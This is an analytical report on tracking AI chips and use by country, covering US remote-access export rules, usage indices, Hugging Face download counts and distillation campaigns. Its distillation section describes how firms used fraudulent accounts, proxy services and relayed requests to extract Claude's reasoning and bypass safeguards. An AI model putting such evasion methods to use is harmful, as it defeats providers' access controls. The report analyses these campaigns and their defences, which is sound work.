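The licence requirement exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each person sees. BIS exempts them because it considers that they don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption matters a great deal to ByteDance, which needs large numbers of chips to rank videos.

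The exception also makes the provider's task harder. For most purposes the rule counts computing power regardless of how the customer uses it, so the provider needs only the customer's identity and the number of chips. To apply the exception, the provider also has to know what the chips are used for. A recommender system has its own pattern of memory use and traffic, but ByteDance also builds language models. A customer with 5,000 chips could use 4,000 for recommendations and 1,000 for something else, and those 1,000 would be above the threshold. Unless the provider had a right to inspect the work, it would probably have to accept a signed statement.

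### Existing customers and the five added countries

A data centre that already served Chinese companies above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If it continues without one, it may "face future export restrictions". The 90 days apply only to these existing services, although Garekar's article describes them as a delay before the whole rule takes effect. Shipments already on their way on 19 November had about 30 days to arrive under the old terms, subject to conditions.

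AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported on 12 November, citing three people familiar with the matter, that some Chinese companies were trying to rent more capacity abroad before Washington tightened the rules. Rentals in late 2026 may therefore be unusually high, and a fall in early 2027 would overstate the rule's lasting effect.

Under a separate part of the rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. The rule describes these countries as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

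Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement for these five countries if the sales are reported. Amazon could put H100s in its own data centre in Singapore without a licence, while a Singaporean competitor would need one. Garekar calls this a two-tier system. But the exemption covers only the destination, so if Amazon planned to rent 1,000 of those H100s to a Chinese company, the shipment would still need a licence under the remote-access part of the rule.

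### Who keeps the records and who receives them

The rule amends the special-reporting and record-keeping parts of the export regulations. For sales to American companies in the five countries, whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must report, according to Morrison Foerster. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly, but lists the American buyers as the ones who file them. The law firm's account is more likely to be right, because export law generally places such duties on the party that makes the transaction.

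BIS should therefore receive a record of nearly every new legal shipment to the five countries, in either a report or a licence application. If those documents include the chip model, number and address, officials could keep a running total in H100-equivalents that is far better than customs data allow. The total would leave out smuggled chips and the many thousands of chips that Megaspeed and others imported before the records start in November 2026.

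The record will be less complete for rented compute. Applicants for a remote-access licence must state who will use the chips and on what scale, so BIS will learn about customers that providers declare to be above the threshold. It won't automatically learn about a customer below the threshold, such as one with 700 H100s, or one whose ownership the provider misjudged.

Companies subject to the export regulations generally have to keep contracts, invoices, correspondence and similar papers for five years and show them to BIS on request. Those papers would usually state how many chips a customer rented and for how long. It's less clear that minute-by-minute logs of power and traffic count as records of a transaction, and providers often delete them after weeks or months. Two years later, an investigator might be able to prove the size of a rental but have no evidence of what the customer did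 with it.

Other American agencies help review licence applications, but the public doesn't see the applications because American law keeps most of what applicants submit confidential. The host country doesn't get a copy under the rule either. Singapore's government could therefore know less than BIS about the chips in Singapore, unless it asks companies for the same data or the two governments agree to share it.

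Some of the most useful information may go to Nvidia. In early November, before the rule, the company reportedly told foreign cloud providers to get at least 51% of their revenue from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). To comply, a provider has to know which customers are Chinese. But the share of revenue from Chinese customers is a poor measure of how much computing power they use. If a provider with 100,000 H100s charged everyone the same price, it could rent 49,000 to Chinese customers and still meet Nvidia's condition. That is 64 times the new rule's licensing threshold.

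### Rented chips inside the United States

The November rule controls exports and later transfers abroad, so it doesn't cover a Chinese company renting a chip that an American cloud company keeps in Virginia. The Carnegie Endowment thinks Chinese companies probably also rent chips in the United States, although much less is known about this than about their rentals elsewhere. It suggests that they prefer other countries because the US government has more legal and practical means of gathering intelligence at home.

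The US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulate exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. The new bill would add remote access to that list, so BIS could require a licence to use a controlled chip over a network, wherever the chip was. BIS would still have to write rules before any such licence was required.

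The bill would also put those rules on firmer legal ground. BIS has said twice that cloud computing was outside its rules, but it now regulates it by controlling the hardware. A court might accept that for chips shipped after 19 November, but it could be more sceptical about a data centre that bought its chips years ago and has only changed tenants. Morrison Foerster describes some of the rule's statements about earlier deployments as "significant but contestable".

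The main dispute over the bill's wording is how much counts as a cloud service. The bill refers to access through a network connection, including the internet or a cloud computing service. Under the standard American definition of cloud computing, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a customer can use finished software that runs on the provider's machines, rent a platform on which to build software, or rent basic infrastructure such as servers, which is the only one of the three that closely resembles possessing a chip.

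On the broadest reading of the definition, a Chinese user of an American booking website would be remotely accessing a controlled item if the site ran on an H100. Nobody seems to want to require a licence for that. Critics of the definition would prefer Congress to name rented infrastructure, so that companies could be sure ordinary software was exempt. The argument for keeping the definition broad is that a narrow one would be easy to avoid. For example, a provider could offer a "training platform" that let customers use 10,000 H100s without technically renting them a server.

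Congress could solve much of this problem by putting a minimum amount of computing power in the bill and letting BIS adjust it. The November rule already exempts anyone who uses less than 12 million TPP, which excludes almost every buyer of ordinary software. A threshold would also settle how the law treats hosted models. The November rule covers "direct or indirect" access to computing power, so it might apply to a Chinese company whose requests to a chatbot kept 800 H100s busy.

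On 4 December, Nanos and colleagues still listed the bill among coming legislation. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### Cost, privacy, jurisdiction and lost business

Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used powers in the 2018 act to put the rule into force without inviting comments first. Companies received 132 pages of new requirements three days before they took effect. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, but the checks already apply. BIS officials must answer companies' questions about the rule, although the bureau has said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the text.

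The direct cost of identity checks is probably modest for large rentals. If a basic ownership check cost $500, a provider with 400 corporate customers would spend $200,000 on checks. One customer near the threshold brings in about $13 million a year. Difficult cases would cost far more, and a small provider may have no export lawyer. BIS could reduce the burden considerably by stating that the threshold applies to each customer and its affiliates, since providers could then ignore small accounts. But many small Chinese customers could then together use any amount of computing power at one site.

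The main test intrudes little on privacy, because a provider can apply the threshold without reading the customer's data. It needs only the customer's name, its owners and the number of chips, and it already has most of this information. The recommender exception is more intrusive, because a provider has to learn something about the job to verify that the exception applies. Companies may also object to giving a foreign government details of their owners and computing plans, particularly if that government's own companies compete with them.

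Foreign governments have a stronger complaint about jurisdiction. The rule can require a Japanese company to ask the US government for permission before it rents a machine in Japan to a customer in Japan, if the customer's parent is Chinese. BIS would answer that the chips depend on American technology and that buyers accept the conditions attached to them. The United States has long applied its export rules to resales abroad on the same grounds. Applying them to rentals extends that principle considerably, however, and buyers of older chips could not have known about the condition when they paid.

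Singapore has responded cautiously. Garekar reports that its ministries said they were studying the measure and exploring "trusted access" for Singaporean companies. They also said they don't condone companies using their association with the country to circumvent other countries' export controls. The American government can put some pressure on reluctant hosts, and has said that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or stricter licensing. Those threats may secure cooperation from a small trading state, but they could also push a government towards Chinese suppliers.

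The rule has had quick commercial effects. AIAIAI.FYI, summarising SemiAnalysis, reports that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business has been delayed or cancelled since the rule. It also reports that Nvidia told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks have put related loans on hold. At $2 per GPU-hour, $12.58 billion would rent about 720,000 H100s for a year or 180,000 for four years. Some of that business is only delayed and may resume once BIS grants licences, so the final loss could be much smaller.

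Supporters of the rule can reply that it is meant to cause much of this loss. If Chinese developers were paying billions of dollars for restricted chips abroad, the old controls didn't cover a large part of their computing power. But that doesn't justify the harm to a Malaysian or Thai company that can't get servers for its local customers because a supplier has stopped all shipments. Patel and colleagues, who favour some restrictions on China, warn that poorly designed ones would damage American interests. A fast licence for data centres with no Chinese customers would avoid some of the damage while still giving BIS a record of the chips.

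SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may now train their models in China and run inference abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That would fit the rule's threshold, because a company can divide inference among many small sites much more easily than a training run. It would also make the training harder to measure, because outsiders would again depend on smuggling estimates and the owners' announcements for clusters in China. A cluster rented in Malaysia, by contrast, has a landlord, a supplier and an invoice that an American official can ask to see.

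## API and chatbot use by country, and accounts that hide their origin

The provider of a hosted model can usually see what its customers do with it, unlike most companies that rent out chips, because every request reaches the provider's servers as readable text. The provider also logs the time, the account and the network address, so its records are more detailed than those of any customs office or data centre.

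Outsiders see only summaries of these logs. The published summaries mostly cover chatbot conversations and leave out software that calls a model through an API. They also count users by apparent location, which some of the heaviest users go to great lengths to disguise.

### Anthropic's usage index

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has published country figures since September 2025. It samples conversations from its chatbot, Claude.ai, and gives each country an index:

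Index = country's share of Claude use ÷ country's share of working-age population

An index of 1 means working-age people in a country use Claude as much as the average. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) gave Denmark 2.1, about twice the average.

India shows why the adjustment matters. According to Anthropic, the country had 5.8% of Claude.ai use in November 2025, second only to the United States. But India also has just under a billion people of working age, about 18.6% of the world total:

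5.8 ÷ 18.6 ≈ 0.31

Indians used Claude less than a third as much per person as the average. Anthropic's published index, which uses data from three months earlier, was 0.27 for India, 4.6 for Singapore and 0.2 for Nigeria.

The index depends on which countries' populations are included in the total. In August 2025 the United States had 21.6% of Claude use, according to Anthropic, and it has about 4.2% of the world's working-age people. Dividing the first share by the second would give an index of about 5.1. That is higher than Singapore's, yet Anthropic ranked Singapore second, behind Israel, and the United States outside the top five. The company must be using a smaller total population, most likely that of the countries where it offers Claude. Leaving out China alone would lower the American index to a little over 4, and India's from 0.31 to about 0.25. The ranking stays the same because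 every index falls in the same proportion, but an index of 1 is then the average for Anthropic's market rather than for the world.

Richer countries tend to score higher. In the August 2025 data, a 1% higher GDP per person went with a 0.7% higher index, so a country twice as rich as another would typically have an index about 60% higher. The gap isn't closing. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that the 20 countries with the highest use per person increased their share of population-adjusted use from 45% to 48% between November 2025 and February 2026. Because of the population adjustment, this is not a share of all Claude use, and a small country with a high index can count for more than India.

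Rankings by total use are less stable. Brazil was third in August 2025, but by November it had dropped out of the top five and Britain had entered it. The countries just behind India had similar shares, so a small change was enough to reorder them.

### Measures that cover several companies

Microsoft's AI User Share, the measure from Misra and colleagues, covers many companies' products. The researchers calculate it by adjusting data from Windows computers for how many people have computers and how many use AI on their phones.

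Two other measures use web traffic. RAND, an American research organisation, compared visits to 20 AI services in 135 countries, and the World Bank has tracked traffic to 60 AI tools. With this method, researchers don't need a provider's cooperation and can compare American and Chinese services in the same country, which they can't do with Anthropic's data.

| Measure | What it counts | Main gaps |
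|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | Conversations on Claude.ai | Other companies' models, API use, countries where Claude isn't available |
| Microsoft's AI User Share | People who use AI tools | Amount of use per person, API use, thin data in Russia, Iran and China |
| RAND | Visits to 20 services | Phone apps, API use, smaller services |
| World Bank | Traffic to 60 tools | Phone apps, API use |

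Web visits are a rough measure of use. A million visits could mean a million people trying a chatbot once or 50,000 people using it 20 times each. Someone who leaves one browser tab open all day may do more work with the chatbot than someone who visits 20 times. Traffic figures also understate use in countries where most people go online by phone and use an app rather than a website. None of the four measures counts use of models that people run on their own hardware.

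### Different rankings for the same countries

Microsoft's and Anthropic's figures for 2025 agree about Singapore but not about the United Arab Emirates or the United States.

| Country | Microsoft's AI User Share | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 1st, 59.4% | Outside the top five |
| Singapore | 2nd, 58.6% | 2nd, 4.6 |
| United States | 23rd, 26.3% | Outside the top five, but 1st in total use |

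By Microsoft's measure, people in Singapore are more than twice as likely as Americans to use AI. But they use Claude only about 15% more than Americans do, if the American index for Claude use is about 4.

Much of the difference probably arises because one measure counts users and the other counts conversations. If half of one country's people used a chatbot once a week and a quarter of another's used one every day, the first country would have twice the user share, but the second would have three and a half times as many conversations per person.

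A country's score also depends on which product is measured. Programmers use Claude heavily, and coding and mathematical tasks made up about a third of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025. A country with many software companies will therefore score higher on Anthropic's index than one where most people use ChatGPT for homework or letters. Microsoft sees Windows computers directly but has to extrapolate to Macs and phones, which makes its measure weaker because these are more common in some countries than in others.

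Microsoft's ranking is a better guide to how familiar a population is with AI, and Anthropic's to how much work people do with one advanced model. Web traffic is the best of these sources for comparing American and Chinese chatbots, particularly in countries where one side's products are unavailable.

### No country ranking for API use

No major developer appears to publish a ranking of countries by API use. Anthropic's January report sorted API requests by task but gave country breakdowns only for Claude.ai. The June 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) reports separate monthly figures for the API and the app, but its main findings don't rank countries by use of either.

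This gap is growing as work moves from the chatbot to the API. From August 2025 to February 2026, the share of coding and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the API, partly because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, generates a lot of API traffic. If a country's programmers switched from the chatbot to Claude Code, its index could fall even if they were using Claude more.

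Conversations also differ greatly in size. According to the June report, a work conversation about building an app uses more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word.) A typical explanation uses about a fifth as many as the median, so building an app can take more than 15 times as much processing as explaining a concept. An index that counted tokens might look quite different from one that counts conversations.

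API figures by country would not reliably show where users are, because most API customers are businesses, and their software often sends requests on behalf of other people. If a German company ran a customer service bot for a Kenyan bank on servers in Virginia, the provider would see a German customer and an American network address, and might not know that the people asking the questions were in Kenya. To measure who benefits, the provider would have to ask its customers where their own users are.

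### The Seychelles and other false locations

The usual way to locate an internet user is to look up their network address in a database. This often works for home connections, but it fails when someone uses a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through a server elsewhere, because the provider sees the server's address. The databases can also be wrong. If a company registered in the Seychelles leases internet addresses to servers in Asia, a database that relies on the registration will place those servers' users in the Seychelles.

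The Seychelles is an outlier in Anthropic's data, and one of these errors may be why. The country has only about 85,000 people of working age, or roughly 0.002% of the population in Anthropic's market. In a sample of a million conversations, 20 from the Seychelles would give it an index of 1, and 200 would give it an index of 10. One busy VPN server or a single software firm could produce that many. Requiring a minimum sample doesn't help much, because with a cut-off of 200 conversations, the Seychelles would appear only if its index was at least 10.

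An error like this can put a country at the top of a ranking but have little effect on the estimated relationship between income and use. Suppose that, in a typical regression of about 100 equally weighted countries, one country were twice as rich as the average and had an index ten times too high. Removing it would lower the estimate of 0.7 by only about 0.01. The effect would be larger in a smaller sample, or if several financial centres had the same problem.

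Larger distortions could come from people in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, such as China, Russia and Iran. Anyone there who uses a VPN gets counted in another country, or not at all if the provider discards VPN traffic. Singapore is a likely place for Chinese users to appear. If 20% of the conversations attributed to Singapore came from China, Singapore's index would be about 3.7 rather than 4.6, and it would lose its second place in Anthropic's ranking if the other countries' figures stayed the same. China's use per person would still look negligible with those conversations added, because its population is so large.

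### The February 2026 accusations

False locations matter more when the customer is a rival developer. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and its answer.

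Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic's complaint is that these companies broke its terms of service and its ban on commercial access from China, which also covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges and Moonshot for more than 3.4 million. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for just over 150,000, or about 1%. It asked Claude to grade answers, write out step-by-step reasoning, and suggest harmless alternatives to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek used these alternatives to steer its models away from topics that China censors.

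The number of accounts is a poor guide to the size of an operation. The companies bought access from proxy services, which resell foreign models to people who can't open an account themselves. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at a time and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, the service opened another. A campaign whose accounts were often closed would therefore seem to involve more accounts than one that escaped notice, even if it collected less.

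### How Anthropic identified the companies

Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three attributions. It looked for accounts that shared network addresses, payment methods or technical details, and for accounts that sent similar requests with coordinated timing. In some cases, other companies had seen the same customers behave the same way on their services.

Those signals can show that hundreds of accounts belong together, but not who runs them. To identify the operators, Anthropic relied mostly on request metadata, the technical information attached to each request. It says it traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the requests with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its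 traffic to that model within 24 hours.

A link to a named employee is strong evidence if the metadata is genuine. Timing is weaker evidence, since many ordinary customers also switch to a new model on the day it comes out. But only Anthropic has the logs, so outsiders can't test either kind of evidence. The company also competes with the developers it accuses and supports export controls on them. That is a good reason to want confirmation from another company's logs, though it doesn't make the accusations wrong.

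There is also an argument about fairness, separate from whether the accusations are true. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of training its models on pirated books.

### Larger campaigns and relayed requests

In September, Anthropic (2026) published much larger figures and accused more companies. The daily averages below are each total divided by the number of days in its period.

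| Company | February 2026 report | September 2026 report | Period of the later figure | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
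| MiniMax | 13 million | – | – | – |

DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. The later totals add up to about 190 million, nearly 12 times the February figure. The periods differ, and some of the increase may come from better detection, so distillation did not necessarily grow twelvefold in half a year.

Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. A programmer with an AI agent that works for hours could also make hundreds of requests in a day, so heavy use of one account justifies a closer look but doesn't prove distillation.

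Not every exchange produces new training data. Zhipu used most of its exchanges over ten days in June to clean up material it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its own systems for developing models. This passes on ability more directly than distillation, because the engineers get working code rather than examples for a model to imitate.

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude. The customers thought they were using a Chinese model, and the developers saved at least some of the answers as training data. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore or Japan.

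This makes the usual records contradict each other. Here is how a request might appear if someone in China asked Moonshot's Kimi model a question and Moonshot forwarded it through a Singapore account:

| Record | Apparent user | Apparent model |
|---|---|---|
| Web traffic estimate | Person in China | Kimi |
| Moonshot's bill to the customer | Person in China | Kimi |
| Claude account details | Customer in Singapore | Claude |

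A web traffic study would count the request as evidence that Chinese AI was popular in China. Anthropic's account records would list it under Singapore until investigators identified the sender.

Some of the relayed requests came from people working for governments. Anthropic believes that one user who analysed surveillance footage from Chengdu was likely affiliated with the Chinese military. An IT operator's requests, sent through DeepSeek, involved data from a Russian agency tied to the defence ministry. These cases are much better evidence of what states do with AI than any national usage figure. But Anthropic found them while investigating distillation, so they don't show how common such use is.

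### The US government's account

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory about distillation. The agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have, since at least late 2024, taken billions of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

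Anthropic notes that other American developers have also reported distillation. OpenAI has called attention to it since early 2025, and Google published a report on it earlier in 2026. Their accounts make it less likely that Anthropic has misread its own logs, though the advisory may rely partly on evidence from the same companies.

The agencies think the campaigns took place "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". The government could have known about the campaigns without ordering them or having access to the results. Whether to count the resulting models as part of China's capability depends on what the state can require of the companies, which API records can't show.

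Some details in the advisory can't be right as written. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used a dozen American models to train R1 and V3. But V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of those models existed. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3.

The list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model. A developer can distil such a model on its own computers without an account, so OpenAI would never receive the requests.

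The advisory also says that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, so distillation may have affected the app figures as well as API traffic. A subscription shared by 20 engineers would look like one very heavy user in whatever country the account appeared to be in.

### How much ability passes through an API

The original form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, trains a small model to match the probabilities that a larger one gives to each possible answer. An API customer usually gets only the finished text, without these probabilities. For this reason, Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that today's distillation is better described as training on synthetic data, meaning data that a model has written.

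A second model can still learn a great deal from a model's text, particularly if it includes the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. The reasoning lets the second model learn the steps for solving a hard problem as well as the correct answer. That is why many of the campaigns tried to make Claude reveal its full reasoning rather than the summary that customers normally see.

People disagree about how much distillation contributes to Chinese models. The American agencies call it the "core" of the companies' AI strategy. Anthropic says that the companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. The agencies base their conclusion on how large and sophisticated the campaigns were, but even large, sophisticated campaigns may not have improved the models much.

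Volume alone gives no clear answer. Anthropic counted exchanges, not tokens. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, the 150,000 exchanges in the February report would have given DeepSeek about 300 million tokens. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 50,000 times as many. At the same rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have produced about 300 billion tokens, equal to about 2% of the size of V3's training data.

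But most of a model's training data is ordinary text that teaches it language and general knowledge. Developers use far smaller sets of chosen examples to teach it to reason, write code or use tools, and 300 billion tokens would be an enormous amount for that purpose. Even 300 million could be useful if the examples were good. DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers, and a grade can improve training even if it is only a few characters long.

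The best test of distillation would be to train the same model with and without another model's outputs and compare the results. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation brought significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use, with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. This is good evidence that the method works, but the gain for Alibaba or Moonshot also depends on how good their models already were and what other data they had. A developer cut off from Claude could use another American model, an open-weight model or its own model's best answers, so Claude's contribution is only its advantage over those alternatives.

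The developers' behaviour suggests they think the advantage is worth having. Alibaba kept sending large numbers of requests after Anthropic banned its first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and Zhipu spent time looking for a model with weaker safeguards. Both could be wrong about the benefits, but they know their own models better than outsiders do.

Distillation also affects what other records show about a country's capability. The American agencies point out that DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million covers the computing for V3 but not any data bought or taken from other models. An analyst who saw only the chips and the finished model might overestimate how efficient DeepSeek's engineers were. Anthropic uses this argument to defend export controls, because it believes people mistake distilled ability for proof that the controls have failed.

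It also argues that large-scale distillation takes advanced chips. Training a large model on billions of tokens does, but sending the requests takes very little computing power. A country with few chips could still collect many answers and use them to improve a small model.

### Safeguards and the resale of transcripts

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) said early evidence suggested that new safeguards had reduced distillers' data collection by about 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers took 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. This reduction can't be applied directly to the earlier totals, which counted exchanges, because a developer could have as many exchanges with Claude as before and get much less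 reasoning from them.

The estimate also depends on what Anthropic can detect. If some developers had found a better way to hide, their requests would disappear from the count just as if they had stopped. Others may have moved to another company's model. When safeguards on Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best generally available model, got in the way of Zhipu's efforts to collect the model's cybersecurity skills, Zhipu switched to an older Claude model and to a rival American developer's best model. One provider's success in blocking such requests can therefore increase them at another without reducing the total by much.

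Some safeguards should also improve the records of who the customers are. Anthropic can now ask holders of suspicious accounts to verify their identity, and it closes the accounts of those who don't, although a proxy service can pay someone else to pass the check. The company also tries to trace groups of accounts to one organisation instead of banning them individually, so that its records identify the customer behind the email addresses.

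The American agencies recommend quietly making answers to suspected distillers less useful for training. This could work well against a real campaign, but a legitimate customer whose requests looked suspicious would get worse answers without knowing why. The agencies also want providers, cloud companies and resellers to share information, because a campaign spread over ten services may look ordinary on each of them. More sharing would help identify who is behind a campaign, but more companies would then hold information about customers who had done nothing wrong.

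No provider can see what happens to an answer after a user receives it. Some proxy services save their customers' conversations and sell them. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, trained on conversations with Claude bought from data vendors, which it would not have needed an account to get. A vendor can sell the same million conversations to five developers, and Anthropic's logs would show only the original requests.

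## Model downloads as a record of where weights go

Most developers who publish their weights put them on the Hub, the website of the American company Hugging Face. The Hub has more than three million public models, and each model's page shows a download count. Journalists often use these counts to judge whether American or Chinese AI is spreading faster.

Download counts cover far more models than any other public record, and they are available daily. But they measure requests for files rather than new copies of a model. The national shares researchers calculate from them are based on where a model's developer is, not where the downloads went.

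### What Hugging Face counts

A model usually consists of several files, so counting every file download would count most users more than once. Hugging Face instead counts requests for certain "query files", according to its *Models Download Stats*. The default is config.json, a short file that describes the model's structure, though software libraries can specify others.

Every request for a query file adds one to the download count, even if the request is only for details about the file. A program that already has a model may send such a request to check that its copy is up to date, and this counts as a download. Downloading the weights without requesting the query file is not counted.

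For GGUF, a file format popular for running compressed models on personal computers, Hugging Face instead counts every file downloaded. Developers often offer one model at several levels of compression, so a user who copies a folder of ten versions adds ten downloads. Hugging Face says most people take only one version.

Automated jobs add many more downloads. Programmers test their software after each change, and the tests often load a small model. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of the Hub's download history, gives the example of vLLM, a program for running models, whose tests download OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone uses. Some people also download a model repeatedly just to raise its count, according to *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads* (Praas, Balland and Ríos, 2025).

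Download counts miss other copies. Lambert and Brand (2026) point out in *The ATOM Report* that a large deployment can count as one download if the user saves the weights and never returns to the public version. Cloud companies may keep their own copies, and some users get models from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

These invented cases show how little the count can have to do with the number of copies:

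| Event | Lasting new copies | Downloads counted |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher downloads a model once | 1 | 1 |
| A test program loads it 1,000 times on temporary machines | 0 | 1,000 |
| A ministry downloads it and copies it to 200 offices | 201 | 1 |
| A university gets it from ModelScope | 1 | 0 |

The running total isn't always stable either. In a post on Hugging Face's forum, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a user who recorded the figures daily reported that some all-time counts had fallen overnight. A cumulative count can fall only if someone corrects it or changes how it is calculated, so monthly figures found by subtracting one total from another may include these adjustments.

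### Removing repeat downloads

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful study. It covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. Several of the researchers work at Hugging Face, and the study uses internal data that the public counts don't include.

In these data, each user adds at most one download per model per day. This removes most of the effect of a test program that runs every few minutes, but someone who loads the same model every day for a year still adds 365 downloads. The data also exclude models with fewer than 200 total downloads, which make up more than half of the 1.88 million models on the Hub but only 2.4% of downloads.

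The main results include only downloads of models that were less than a year old at the time. Old software keeps downloading old models automatically, and without an age limit those models would dominate the results. The limit also excludes some real use, such as a hospital downloading a reliable two-year-old model. The researchers tried a six-month limit and no limit, and the overall pattern was similar. Downloads became less concentrated in a few models and developers after the early years, then more concentrated again in 2025.

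### Why China's share is 17%, 41% or 44%

In the study, Chinese developers account for 17.1% of downloads of models released between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers for 15.8%. Other published shares are much higher. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports 44.2% for China and 27.9% for the United States. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share at 41%. Lambert and Brand's totals imply 56%.

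| Chinese share | Source | Period | Models included | Repeat downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.1% | *Economies of Open Intelligence* | August 2024 to August 2025 | Released in that period | At most one per user, model and day |
| 41% | Hugging Face | February 2025 to February 2026 | Not specified | Not specified |
| 44.2% | The Decoder | 2025 | Less than a year old | Included |
| 56% | Lambert and Brand | November 2023 to March 2026 | About 1,500 language models | Included, apart from some early spikes |

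Counting repeat downloads changes the totals most. The Decoder's table gives Chinese models 2.7 billion downloads in 2025 alone, more than the 2.2 billion that Longpre and colleagues counted worldwide in over five years. Both figures come from the same research project, but its public dashboard uses Hugging Face's public counts, which include repeats.

Counting repeat downloads raises the share of companies whose models run in automated software, such as Alibaba with its small Qwen models. People who use LM Studio, a desktop program for running models, need to download each model only once. Unaffiliated individuals and international groups therefore have 57.6% of downloads when repeats are excluded, but only 21.1% in The Decoder's table, which includes them.

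This also changes the denominator. With both of those groups left out, the Chinese share is 40% without repeats (17.1 ÷ 42.4) and 56% with them (44.2 ÷ 78.9). Repeats affect China's lead over the United States more. Chinese models had 8% more downloads than American ones when repeats are excluded, and nearly 60% more when they are counted.

It is harder to tell what the 41% measures. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the period it covers and an American share of 36.5%, which leaves 22.5% for everyone else. That is too little for a count in which individuals and international groups have 57.6%, so the 41% probably includes repeats or leaves out many models that have no home country. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*, still gave the 41% as the current share in August 2026, six months after the period ended.

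Much of the apparent growth from 17% to 41% to 44% comes from differences in counting rules, but some of it is real. By Lambert and Brand's count, cumulative downloads of Chinese models rose from 97 million in March 2025 to 1.15 billion a year later, so a count without repeats would probably put China's share above 17% today.

Lambert and Brand's own share is high partly because they include only leading language models from China, the United States and Europe. They leave out image generators, search models and most of what individuals publish. They also removed unusual spikes from the data up to July 2025 but not from later data, and China overtook the United States in late July. Chinese models were already gaining quickly, so the change in method probably didn't create the lead, but it may have exaggerated how fast the lead grew.

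That lead also depends on a single company. Qwen had 942 million of the 1.15 billion Chinese downloads by March 2026. Without it, China would have had about 210 million, compared with 723 million for the United States.

### Who gets credit for an altered model

Someone who downloads a compressed copy of Qwen usually gets it from a third party. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that the Hub had 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, only 54 from Qwen. A simple count attributes each download to whoever made the conversion.

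Crediting downloads of repackaged models to the original developers could change national shares substantially. LM Studio's community account, which repackages other developers' models, had 16.4% of downloads in the year to August 2025, compared with 17.1% for all Chinese developers together. If half of LM Studio's downloads were of Chinese models, China's share would rise to about 25%.

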